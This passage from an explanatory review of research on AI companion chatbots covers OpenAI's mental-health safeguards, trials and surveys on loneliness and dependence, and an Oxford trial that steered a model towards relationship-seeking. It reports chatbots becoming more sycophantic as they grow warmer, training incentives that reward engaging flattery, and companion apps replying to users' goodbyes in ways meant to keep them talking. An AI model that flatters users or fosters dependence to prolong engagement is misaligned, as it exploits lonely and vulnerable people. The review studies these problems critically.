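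The clinicians' ratings are probably the most trustworthy figures in the table, because OpenAI wrote the standard behind the automated scores and trained the model to meet it. The clinicians rated deliberately difficult conversations, which may be why the improvements they found look smaller. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so there may be no single right response to some conversations.

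For everyday use, OpenAI reported the percentage falls but not the starting rates. A 65% fall could be a drop from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI had admitted a weakness in long conversations, and it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in them on a new set of hard cases.

All these results measure what ChatGPT writes, not whether fewer users became dependent, lost touch with reality or died. Better responses should help, but measuring how much would require following users over time.

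One of OpenAI's own examples also suggests that the aims can conflict. When a user says they prefer talking to AI, the improved ChatGPT discourages reliance by telling them that they deserve connection with other people. But it also says it is "really glad" they enjoy talking to it and ends with a question, and both the tone and the question can keep the conversation going.

OpenAI also changed the service around the model. ChatGPT now gives more users access to crisis lines and suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI did not report a separate effect for the break reminders. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also began using an age-prediction system to apply stricter safeguards to users it judges to be children.

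OpenAI planned a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that would refuse to flirt and would not discuss suicide even in a story. The rule on suicide would close the loophole that OpenAI says Adam Raine used. It could also block a teenager who is writing honestly about a friend's suicide, so what ChatGPT says instead matters as much as the refusal.

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults starting that December, but OpenAI later postponed the launch. Such a feature would make ChatGPT more like Replika. Mistaking a child for an adult would also become more harmful, because the child could lose the stricter safeguards and gain access to sexual conversations.

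## Whether companions relieve loneliness or deepen it

The lawsuits concern a small number of people whose conversations with a chatbot ended very badly. Many more people talk to chatbots because they are lonely, and the research on whether this helps looks contradictory. Loneliness falls within fifteen minutes of starting a chat, but in year-long surveys, people who use chatbots more for company tend to report feeling worse.

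### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence of a benefit comes from four experiments that De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They built a companion called Jessie and scored loneliness out of 100 by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel left out". In the first experiment, paid online participants spent fifteen minutes in one of five ways:

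| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread, after participants chatted with Jessie. Researchers generally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Chatting with another participant had about the same effect, so De Freitas and colleagues conclude that a companion relieves loneliness as well as a person does. But with only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two. It was also a weak test of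 human company, because the person was a stranger who had signed up for the same paid task.

The second row is weak evidence on whether it helps to believe that Jessie is human. Most people who received that version realized that Jessie wasn't human, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis. The remaining 32 were no longer a random group, and they started out 9 points lonelier than the people who knew they were talking to a chatbot.

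A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, is more convincing. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but the model was given different instructions for different participants. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with the caring companion and by 2.1 points after one with a formal assistant. It rose by 0.5 points after a chat with a bot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The companion's advantage was 0.38 standard deviations over the assistant and 0.50 over the limited bot, so the persona seems to matter a good deal.

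De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to feeling heard, which participants rated at 71 out of 100 for the companion and 25 for the assistant. That is plausible, but participants gave these ratings after the chat, so those who had cheered up for some other reason may have rated Jessie more generously. Asking about loneliness before the chat doesn't explain the result. In a further experiment, 713 people answered the loneliness questions only afterwards, and those who had talked to the companion still scored 11 points lower on loneliness than those who had talked to the limited bot.

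The remaining experiment lasted a week. Of the people who completed all seven days, 314 talked to Jessie for fifteen minutes a day and 362 only answered the loneliness questions. Each chat lowered loneliness by an average of 5.9 points, or 0.20 standard deviations. After chatting, the Jessie group was about 5 points less lonely than the other group, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

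The daily relief did not build up over the week. Loneliness fell in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day among people who used Jessie and 1.4 points a day among people who only filled in the questionnaire. In a later review, De Freitas describes the benefit as immediate rather than lasting. Short-term relief is still worth something to a lonely person, but it doesn't show that the person will be less lonely next month.

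### Trials lasting two weeks or more

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, ran a longer test with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students either chatted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in the texting group.

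This seems to contradict the finding that Jessie was as good as a human stranger, but the human strangers were very different. An anonymous online worker is gone after fifteen minutes, while a fellow first-year could become a friend or introduce the student to others. De Freitas notes that the paired students had also met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions. These differences could explain why the human partner did better in this trial. They don't explain why Sam did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal, even though a companion beat journaling in a single session. Duration is the more likely reason, since relief that wears off between chats may not show up in a measure of loneliness over two weeks.

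Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or play word games without AI for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants completed a 20-question loneliness scale four times, along with an 18-question scale of social health, which covers matters such as belonging to a community. Neither loneliness nor social health differed significantly between the groups.

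The trial makes a large effect in either direction unlikely, at least at ten minutes a day, but it can't rule out a small one. A simple comparison of two groups of about 92 people would usually miss a difference much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The participants also had not sought out Replika, and most were married or in a relationship.

Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. They call this a possible cause for concern. But they measured impact as an answer's distance from neutral in either direction, so on a seven-point scale, answers of 2 (harmful) and 6 (helpful) would get the same score. The result therefore suggests who is most affected by a companion, but doesn't show whether the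 effect is bad.

The largest of these trials lasted four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported on 981 people. They assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, roughly 11 per person per day. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

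Another version of the paper's abstract does report differences between conditions, including slightly more loneliness after personal conversations and some early benefits from voice. Because the two versions disagree, designing a product around either pattern would be unwise. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Its heaviest users had the worst outcomes, but loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

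The same trial did change something else. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report how participants answered when asked whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI:

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human after 28 days | Preference for AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
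| Non-personal | little change | little change |

Growing used to ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, because people who discussed non-personal topics with it had as much practice. Shi and colleagues argue that one good experience of confiding in AI makes people more likely to do it again, and that they eventually confide less in each other. This could happen, but the figures only record stated preferences, and the trial found no significant difference between the conditions in how much people socialised. Either a month is too short for a changed preference to alter behaviour, or many people who say they would confide in an AI still contact their friends.

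Most ordinary use is also less personal than use in the trial. Shi and colleagues cite reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. Research cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a small number of users account for much of this emotional use, so an average across all users could hide large effects on them.

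Two longer studies of students are more favourable. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students without the app. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that among severely lonely students in China, loneliness fell more after one, three and five months in those who used Replika than in those who received standard psychological support. The Replika users also became less socially anxious.

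The Chinese result is hard to reconcile with the idea that companions give only momentary relief. Unlike the participants in the 21-day Replika trial, these students were already severely lonely, so they had more room to improve and perhaps fewer people to talk to instead. Expectations may also have affected the result, because students know whether they have received a new app that is supposed to help. The benefit is plausible for very isolated people, but other researchers should repeat the study before anyone recommends Replika as a treatment.

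### Which comes first over a year

No trial has lasted a year, so the longer-term evidence comes from repeated surveys of the same people. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for twelve months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one of the four surveys and 979 completed all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, which included asking it for advice on life decisions.

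Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. For these results, they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected.

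The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. The two measures might differ because chatbots affect how isolated people feel without changing how many friends they have. Or the result on the single question may be partly due to chance, which is more likely in an exploratory analysis. Folk and Dunn urge caution. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that even small increases in use made a difference to loneliness, but a detectable difference can be too small to matter much.

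Hedrih reports that the researchers also asked about events such as a break-up or a move, and that these did not predict more chatbot use. Such events are therefore less likely to explain the link, but something else could, such as slowly developing depression.

### The displacement estimate, worked by hand

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tested directly for social displacement. They surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States, then surveyed 439 of them again an average of twelve months later. Participants reported how intensively they used the app and how much time they spent with people face to face. They also answered six questions about their well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and social support.

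People tended to keep using chatbots, and among the 331 still doing so a year later, the number who described them at least partly as companions rose from 173 to 217. People who had used the app intensively at the start were also more likely to use it for companionship a year later, after accounting for how much they had initially used it for that purpose.

For displacement, the researchers estimated two links. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association between use and well-being that runs through time with people:

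$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.024$$

This difference is so small that it would move someone from the middle of the well-being ranking only to about the 49th percentile. The well-being score runs from 1 to 7 and has a standard deviation of about 1.4 (estimated from the spread and consistency of its six questions), so the difference is about 0.03 points. A few people could still have given up their friends for a chatbot, but an average difference this small doesn't suggest that most users have.

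Zhang and colleagues say that lower in-person interaction mainly explains the link between companion use and lower well-being. Their own estimates don't really support "mainly":

| People included | Association through in-person time | Remaining association |
|---|---|---|
| All 439 who returned | −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024 | −0.06 |
| The 331 still using chatbots | −0.16 × 0.14 ≈ −0.022 | −0.11 |

In-person time accounts for less than a third of the association in the full group and about a sixth among continuing users. The researchers point out that the remaining −0.06 is not statistically significant, but it is still the larger estimate, and the −0.11 is significant. If companion use does lower well-being, most of the effect must come from something other than fewer hours with people. (Worse sleep would be one candidate.)

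Reverse causation is a serious problem here. Although the study lasted a year, the calculation takes its figures for app use, in-person time and well-being from the second survey, and the first survey didn't ask about in-person time. The study therefore can't show that anyone's social life shrank. If a user became depressed in month ten, stopped going out and started talking to a character every evening, the calculation would give the same negative number even if the character had no effect or was helping a little.

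The researchers adjusted the well-being estimate for how people had felt a year earlier, but they did not make that adjustment when estimating the link between app use and in-person time. The −0.17 may therefore partly reflect unhappy or solitary people being drawn to the app. How intensively people used the app at the start had no significant direct association with their well-being a year later. When the researchers replaced later use with mixtures of earlier and later use, the association stayed negative but weakened as they gave earlier use more weight. This could happen if current unhappiness accounts for some of the current use, or if recent use matters more than earlier use.

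Dropout adds another uncertainty. Of the original participants, 63% did not return, mostly because they had left the survey website. Each standard deviation of more intense use reduced the odds of returning by about 37%, and each standard deviation of higher well-being reduced them by about 27%. The missing people therefore probably include many heavy users who were doing well, and losing them could make heavy use look worse than it is. But people whose lives got much worse during the year may also have stopped taking surveys. Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout statistically, but the correction can't show what happened to the people who didn't return.

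Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this doesn't by itself show that people became less satisfied. The first figure includes everyone, and the second only those who returned, who had been less happy on average from the start.

### Who gains and who loses

The trials and the long surveys have different results partly because they study different people. A trial asks someone who may never have wanted a companion to use one for ten minutes a day. A survey of Character.AI users covers people who chose the app, kept it for at least a month and often used it for much longer each day. A harm that affects only heavy users who chose the app could therefore appear in the surveys but not in the trials, even if both kinds of study were perfect.

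A user's social life probably matters as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Very lonely students in the Chinese study benefited, which seems to conflict with this finding. But the Stanford finding compares people who already used companions in different ways, and those with few friends who seek support may be having the hardest time. The Chinese study compared lonely students with other lonely students, which is a better way to judge whether Replika helped them, although it doesn't show what happens after years of use.

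Companions may also meet one social need without meeting another. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds got a stronger sense of care and belonging from the AI, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. A user like Dana could feel cared for by Theo and still be lonely because no one had come to dinner. Because this was a single survey, it can't show whether people with close bonds would have been lonelier without them.

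A trial with existing heavy users would help settle whether companions relieve loneliness or deepen it. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen half to cut down for three months, then compare loneliness and time with friends in both halves. The people who cut down should improve if companions cause loneliness, but feel worse if companions mostly comfort people who are already lonely. The researchers would have to watch closely for distress, which some users experienced when Replika changed.

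### Signs of dependence

Loneliness studies don't show whether people can stop using companions. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. They extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions and identified ten roles the companions played, such as soulmate, philosopher and coach. They matched the harms users described to six signs of behavioural addiction, including using the chatbot to change one's mood, anxiety after quitting, repeated failure to quit, and disruption to the rest of life.

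AI romantic partners were often associated with changing one's mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%), while disruption to relationships and personal goals was more common with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). These figures are a reason not to assume that romance is the risky use and coaching the healthy one. Damage to the rest of a person's life is a much stronger sign of addiction than turning to something for comfort, which people also do with novels and music.

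But the figures don't establish that coaches are more addictive. Someone whose work or marriage is already in trouble has more reason to want a coach, and may describe that trouble in the same post. The sample is also unusual, because Replika's forum supplied 62% of the posts and the researchers kept only the more popular posts from Character.AI's much larger forum. No clinician assessed any of the users.

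Nguyen and colleagues examined conversations rather than people's accounts of them. They analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing any that were entirely fictional role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or weakens a person's control over their own decisions. This concept is close to emotional dependence. They recorded harm separately so that frequent use or affection for a chatbot would not count as harm by definition.

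At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 histories (63%), but in only about 10% of users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 12 histories (10.5%). Users expected the chatbot to care about them, returned to it repeatedly for support, or became less confident in their own judgement. Harm depended on the combination, such as deferring to the chatbot while distressed and having nobody else to ask, and no single behaviour reliably indicated it.

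These percentages can't be applied to all users, because people chose whether to donate their chats. Also, among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, half had histories covering a few hours or less, which is too little time to see a habit develop.

Still, the study suggests that checking one message at a time is a poor way to detect dependence. "Can I talk to you about this?" is harmless once, but might be worrying if it is the fortieth message like it in a week from someone who no longer asks anyone else. Openly available language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well in at least one set-up, so a company could look for these patterns across a user's conversations. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding gradually as the signs accumulate, which seems better than interrupting everyone who says something affectionate to a chatbot.

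## A trial that varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

In a trial published in December 2025, Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave everyone the same chatbot but varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. They define a relationship-seeking chatbot as one that jokes, claims feelings and experiences, gradually reveals things about itself and shows that it is invested in the user. Comparing people with and without companions can't show which part of a companion's behaviour matters.

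### How a steering vector works

A language model handles text as numbers. Llama-3.1-70B, the open model in this trial, turns each word or part of a word into a list of 8,192 numbers and passes it through 80 layers, each of which adjusts the list. These intermediate numbers, called activations, carry information about style as well as meaning. If friendly replies tend to go with activations shifted in one direction, researchers can make the replies friendlier by pushing the activations that way while the model writes. The list of numbers they add is a steering vector:

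$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the activations at one layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is a multiplier that sets how strongly the model is steered. As a toy example with two numbers instead of 8,192, let $h = (1.0, 2.0)$ and $v = (0.6, -0.2)$. The activations become $(1.3, 1.9)$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $(0.4, 2.2)$ with $\lambda = -1$. With $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual.

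To find $v$, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. Training then adjusted $v$ to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(d\,\beta\,[\Delta_T - \Delta_O]\big)$$

$\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_O$ are the changes that steering makes to the log-probabilities of the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies, respectively. The software randomly sets $d$ to $+1$, which adds the vector, or $-1$, which subtracts it. $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The formula therefore rewards a vector that favours the relationship-seeking reply when added and the relationship-avoiding reply when subtracted. The model's weights stay fixed.

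Suppose Dana tells the steered model that the interview went badly. These replies are invented, but they show the kind of change involved:

| $\lambda$ | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| −1 | Review the questions you found difficult and prepare answers for future applications. |
| 0 | I'm sorry to hear that. Would you like to go over what happened? |
| +0.5 | Oh no, I was really hoping this one would work out for you. What did they ask? |
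| +1 | My heart sank when I read that! I once cried all the way home from an interview. Tell me everything. |

A prompt could ask for the same styles, but the user can add text that contradicts it. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who said things like "act more like a tool" halfway through a conversation. Prompted models dropped by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, which nearly erased the instruction's effect, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25. That test used multipliers of ±1.5, stronger than any in the trial, so the trial's weaker settings may have been less stable. Steering also gave finer control. Raising $\lambda$ by 1 increased the score by 2.4 points, while the equivalent change in a prompt increased it by 1.8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.8 for GPT-4o.

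*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) notes that steering's effects vary from one input to another and are unreliable for many behaviours. Kirk and colleagues so ran a calibration study in which 297 people rated the steered model's conversations. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with $\lambda$, and the replies stayed about equally coherent for $\lambda$ between −1 and +1.

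The model's sycophancy rose along with its relationship-seeking, from 37% on a standard test at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 89% at $\lambda = 1.5$. The trial used a narrower range of $\lambda$, but people who received a warmer chatbot probably also received a more flattering one, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

### Who talked to what

The main trial ran for four weeks in spring 2025 with 2,028 UK adults. Each person was to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, making 20 daily sessions. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned three things:

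- the multiplier, which was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1
- the subject, either personal matters such as health and relationships or debates about UK policy
- whether the chatbot had a memory, in the form of summaries of earlier conversations

Crossing these gives 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. Dropout was low, and 1,820 people reached the end.

Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. This group helps show which effects need repeated use. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within each one.

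Most of the headline results compare the average of the two warm versions ($\lambda$ of 0.5 and 1) with the average of the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1):

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
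| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The cold versions were colder than the ordinary model, so these differences overstate what would happen if a company made a normal assistant warmer. A 6-point difference in sadness, for example, could come partly from people being unusually glad to stop using a cold chatbot.

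### Moderate warmth had the most appeal

Of the five doses of relationship-seeking, 0.5 produced the most engagement, the strongest attachment, the largest shift towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and the greatest intention to seek AI companionship. These effects were weaker at the higher dose of 1.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. When a chatbot claims to have cried on the way home, the user may remember that it couldn't have. The calibration study makes it unlikely that people were just reacting to garbled text.

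The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the trial tested no levels between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. The peak is also an average across participants, most of whom had not sought a companion. Someone who has paid for a Replika spouse may well prefer a level of relationship-seeking that most of these participants found excessive.

The advantage of warmth also shrank with time. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement, and by the twentieth they scored 4 points higher. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people liking the cold versions more, and the rest came from their tiring slightly of the warm ones.

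Similarly, personal conversations were at first more engaging than political ones, but over the month they were no more engaging on average, and participants rated them about 4 points less helpful.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a long-term smoker can crave cigarettes that give little pleasure. Kirk and colleagues argue that relationship-seeking AI begins to create the same kind of gap between wanting and liking.

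There is fairly clear evidence that participants liked the chatbot slightly less as the weeks went on. They also came to feel less connected to it and less understood by it, especially with the warm versions.

The evidence on wanting is less convincing. The main measure of wanting was a weekly question about whether participants felt sad that their conversations had finished. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and more steeply with warmer versions, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot permanently. Someone might be sadder about the last conversation than about a weekend's break even if their desire to talk to the chatbot hadn't changed.

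Attachment researchers also mean more than sadness by separation distress. De Freitas includes grief, depression and a longing to restore the relationship. A person can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling any of these.

Kirk and colleagues also used a second measure, based on behaviour rather than reported feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Among people who had used the chatbot for a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% after a single session. Those who said goodbye also reported much more sadness than those who left straight away (66 against 36 on the 100-point scale).

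However, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions overall than to the cold ones. Moderate warmth drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also drew a surprising number. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious about how it would respond. That fits the finding that 16% of those who said goodbye to it felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A goodbye can apparently express curiosity or politeness as well as attachment.

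Stated intentions are better evidence. After a month, people who used a warm version said they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who used a cold one, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for their initial inclination. People who had only one session showed no such effect a month later. These results fit Shi and colleagues' argument that turning to AI for support makes people more likely to do so again.

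But Kirk and colleagues set the number of sessions and paid people to attend, so they couldn't see whether anyone would have sought out the chatbot unprompted, used it for longer than planned or struggled to stop. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's work, says that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. The trial only shows that they expected to seek more of it.

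Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's ratings changed over the month:

| Liking | Sadness at the end of the week | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 44.8% |
| Falling | Falling | 19.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 12.7% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.4% |

They treat the last group as showing signs of dependency. They estimate that one more person would join this group for every 20 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 26%. The estimate is one more for every 12 when personal conversations with a warm chatbot are compared with political conversations with a cold one.

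Calling this group dependent goes too far, because emotional dependence would require that they had trouble giving the chatbot up, and the trial doesn't show that. The classification depends only on the direction of each change, so it includes a person who liked the chatbot very slightly less and was very slightly sadder at the end. About a fifth of the people with a cold, formal chatbot also fit the profile, and it is hard to believe that so many were becoming dependent on it. The difference between the groups is more informative than the percentages, and it suggests that warmth makes some people sadder at the end even as they like the chatbot less.

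### Well-being, memory and beliefs about consciousness

Well-being did not measurably differ between people who used warm and cold versions, even though people became more attached to the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one mostly for mood and anxiety and one mostly for loneliness and social contact. The difference between warm and cold was −0.02 standard deviations on the first and +0.05 on the second. The margins of error make an effect larger than about 0.1 in either direction unlikely, so this is stronger evidence of a small or zero effect than the three-week Replika trial. Warm versions did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 3 points more than cold ones, but this benefit also faded.

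The subject of conversation made a small difference. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. This does not mean the personal conversations harmed them, because they were about the same as the single-session group, while the policy group was 0.16 standard deviations better off. Kirk and colleagues call this an opportunity cost, since the time could have gone to something more beneficial. That may be right, but it relies on the non-random comparison between the two studies. It would also be a weak basis for advising lonely people to debate policy with a chatbot every day.

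Personal conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for a warm manner. Part of this difference comes from measuring reliance by whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice or used its information. People have more to act on after talking about a difficult manager than after debating planning law.

Memory had little effect. Participants clearly noticed it, but it did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it didn't affect their well-being. It did move them about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend. People thought the warm versions were more personalised even when those versions had no memory, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of being remembered. The lawsuits against OpenAI list memory among ChatGPT's dangerous features, and this trial gives that claim little support. But the chatbot had only summaries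 of a month of short chats to draw on, and a companion that can bring up a conversation from two years ago might have a different effect.

The warm versions also changed people's beliefs about AI in general. After a month, participants who had used them were 11 points more likely than the cold group to say that AI seems conscious, and about 5 points more inclined to believe that it really is, though most people remained sceptical. The belief that AI really is conscious kept rising as the chatbot sought a relationship more strongly, so the version that made the most extravagant claims about itself raised it the most, even though people liked that version less. A single session had no such effect.

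### Who responded most

Heavy AI users reported 11 points more sadness when the conversations ended than people who had rarely or never used AI, and were 20 points more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards. Religious participants and those from ethnic minorities also became more attached on several measures. Lonelier people found the chatbot less engaging but were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

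These groups reacted more to all versions of the chatbot, including the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues also tested whether any group responded more strongly to the combination of warmth and personal conversation, and none of 104 tests gave a significant result. The trial therefore does not show that these groups are especially vulnerable to companions.

The trial is also a poor guide to the most worrying cases. Its participants were adults who talked to a plain, unnamed assistant for a few minutes a day. They had a button to report harm and received advice about support at the end of each week. Sewell Setzer, by contrast, was 14 and had chosen a character he already loved. The trial also tested only one model. A newer one might express the same warmth more skilfully, and the most appealing dose could then be higher.

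### The trend across models and training on first impressions

Kirk and colleagues compared these doses with real assistants by giving 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The typical 2025 model scored about the same as the trial's chatbot at $\lambda = 0.28$, which is between the ordinary Llama model and the dose that people found most appealing.

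One reply to each prompt is a limited sample of how a model behaves. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), which compared eight models with human supporters, found that relationship-building changes during a conversation, depending on how the user's disclosures develop. Two models with the same score for an opening reply could therefore behave very differently after an hour. Kirk and colleagues also tested the models directly, without the personas and instructions that companies add in their apps.

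Sycophancy hasn't clearly risen in the same way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested was sycophantic, but the increase since 2024 was small and not statistically significant. Steering Llama to be warmer made it more sycophantic, so one might have expected warmth and sycophancy to rise together. Developers may have worked to reduce flattery while leaving the friendly tone alone, or the two studies' results may differ because they used different models and tests.

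The trend may not continue, either. An increase of 0.95 points a year is roughly 0.4 on the trial's $\lambda$ scale, so one more year at that rate would have taken the typical model past 0.5, where extra warmth starts to put people off. Companies would then have a commercial reason to stop. Many users also found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, so new models are not always warmer than the ones before them.

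Kirk and colleagues blame part of the rise on how developers train models. Developers commonly collect people's preferences after a single short interaction and train the model to produce the replies that people preferred. In the trial, the warm versions had their largest lead at that stage, 11 points after one session, which was nearly three times their lead after a month.

Waiting a month to ask users for ratings would weaken the incentive but not remove it, because people still found the warm versions more engaging at the end. Measuring whether users return, as Chai did, could even strengthen the incentive, because if people keep wanting a chatbot they enjoy less, their return visits will make it look better than their ratings do.

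Kirk and Summerfield argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that AI should balance users' immediate well-being against their long-term autonomy and their relationships with other people. The trial shows how hard it would be to turn this into a training signal. Well-being scores after four weeks did not distinguish the warm versions from the cold ones, so a developer who trained on those scores alone would have had no reason to prefer either, and helpfulness ratings would not have settled the choice. The versions differed instead in engagement, attachment and users' beliefs about what the chatbot is, and a developer would have to decide how much of each is good for people before training a model on them.

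## What companion apps say when a user tries to leave

Kirk and colleagues fixed the number of sessions in their trial, and nobody earned anything if a participant stayed longer. But companion apps that sell adverts or extra messages earn more from longer conversations, and a goodbye is a clear sign that a conversation is about to end. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how the apps respond when a user says goodbye.

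De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to software at all, by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in 12% of 20,810 with Flourish, a well-being companion, and in 12% of those from the week-long loneliness experiment with Jessie. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half did at some of the longest lengths. The researchers conclude that engaged users are especially likely to say goodbye. That may be true, but they searched whole conversations rather than just the endings, so longer ones also had more chances to contain a match.

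### The audit of 1,200 replies

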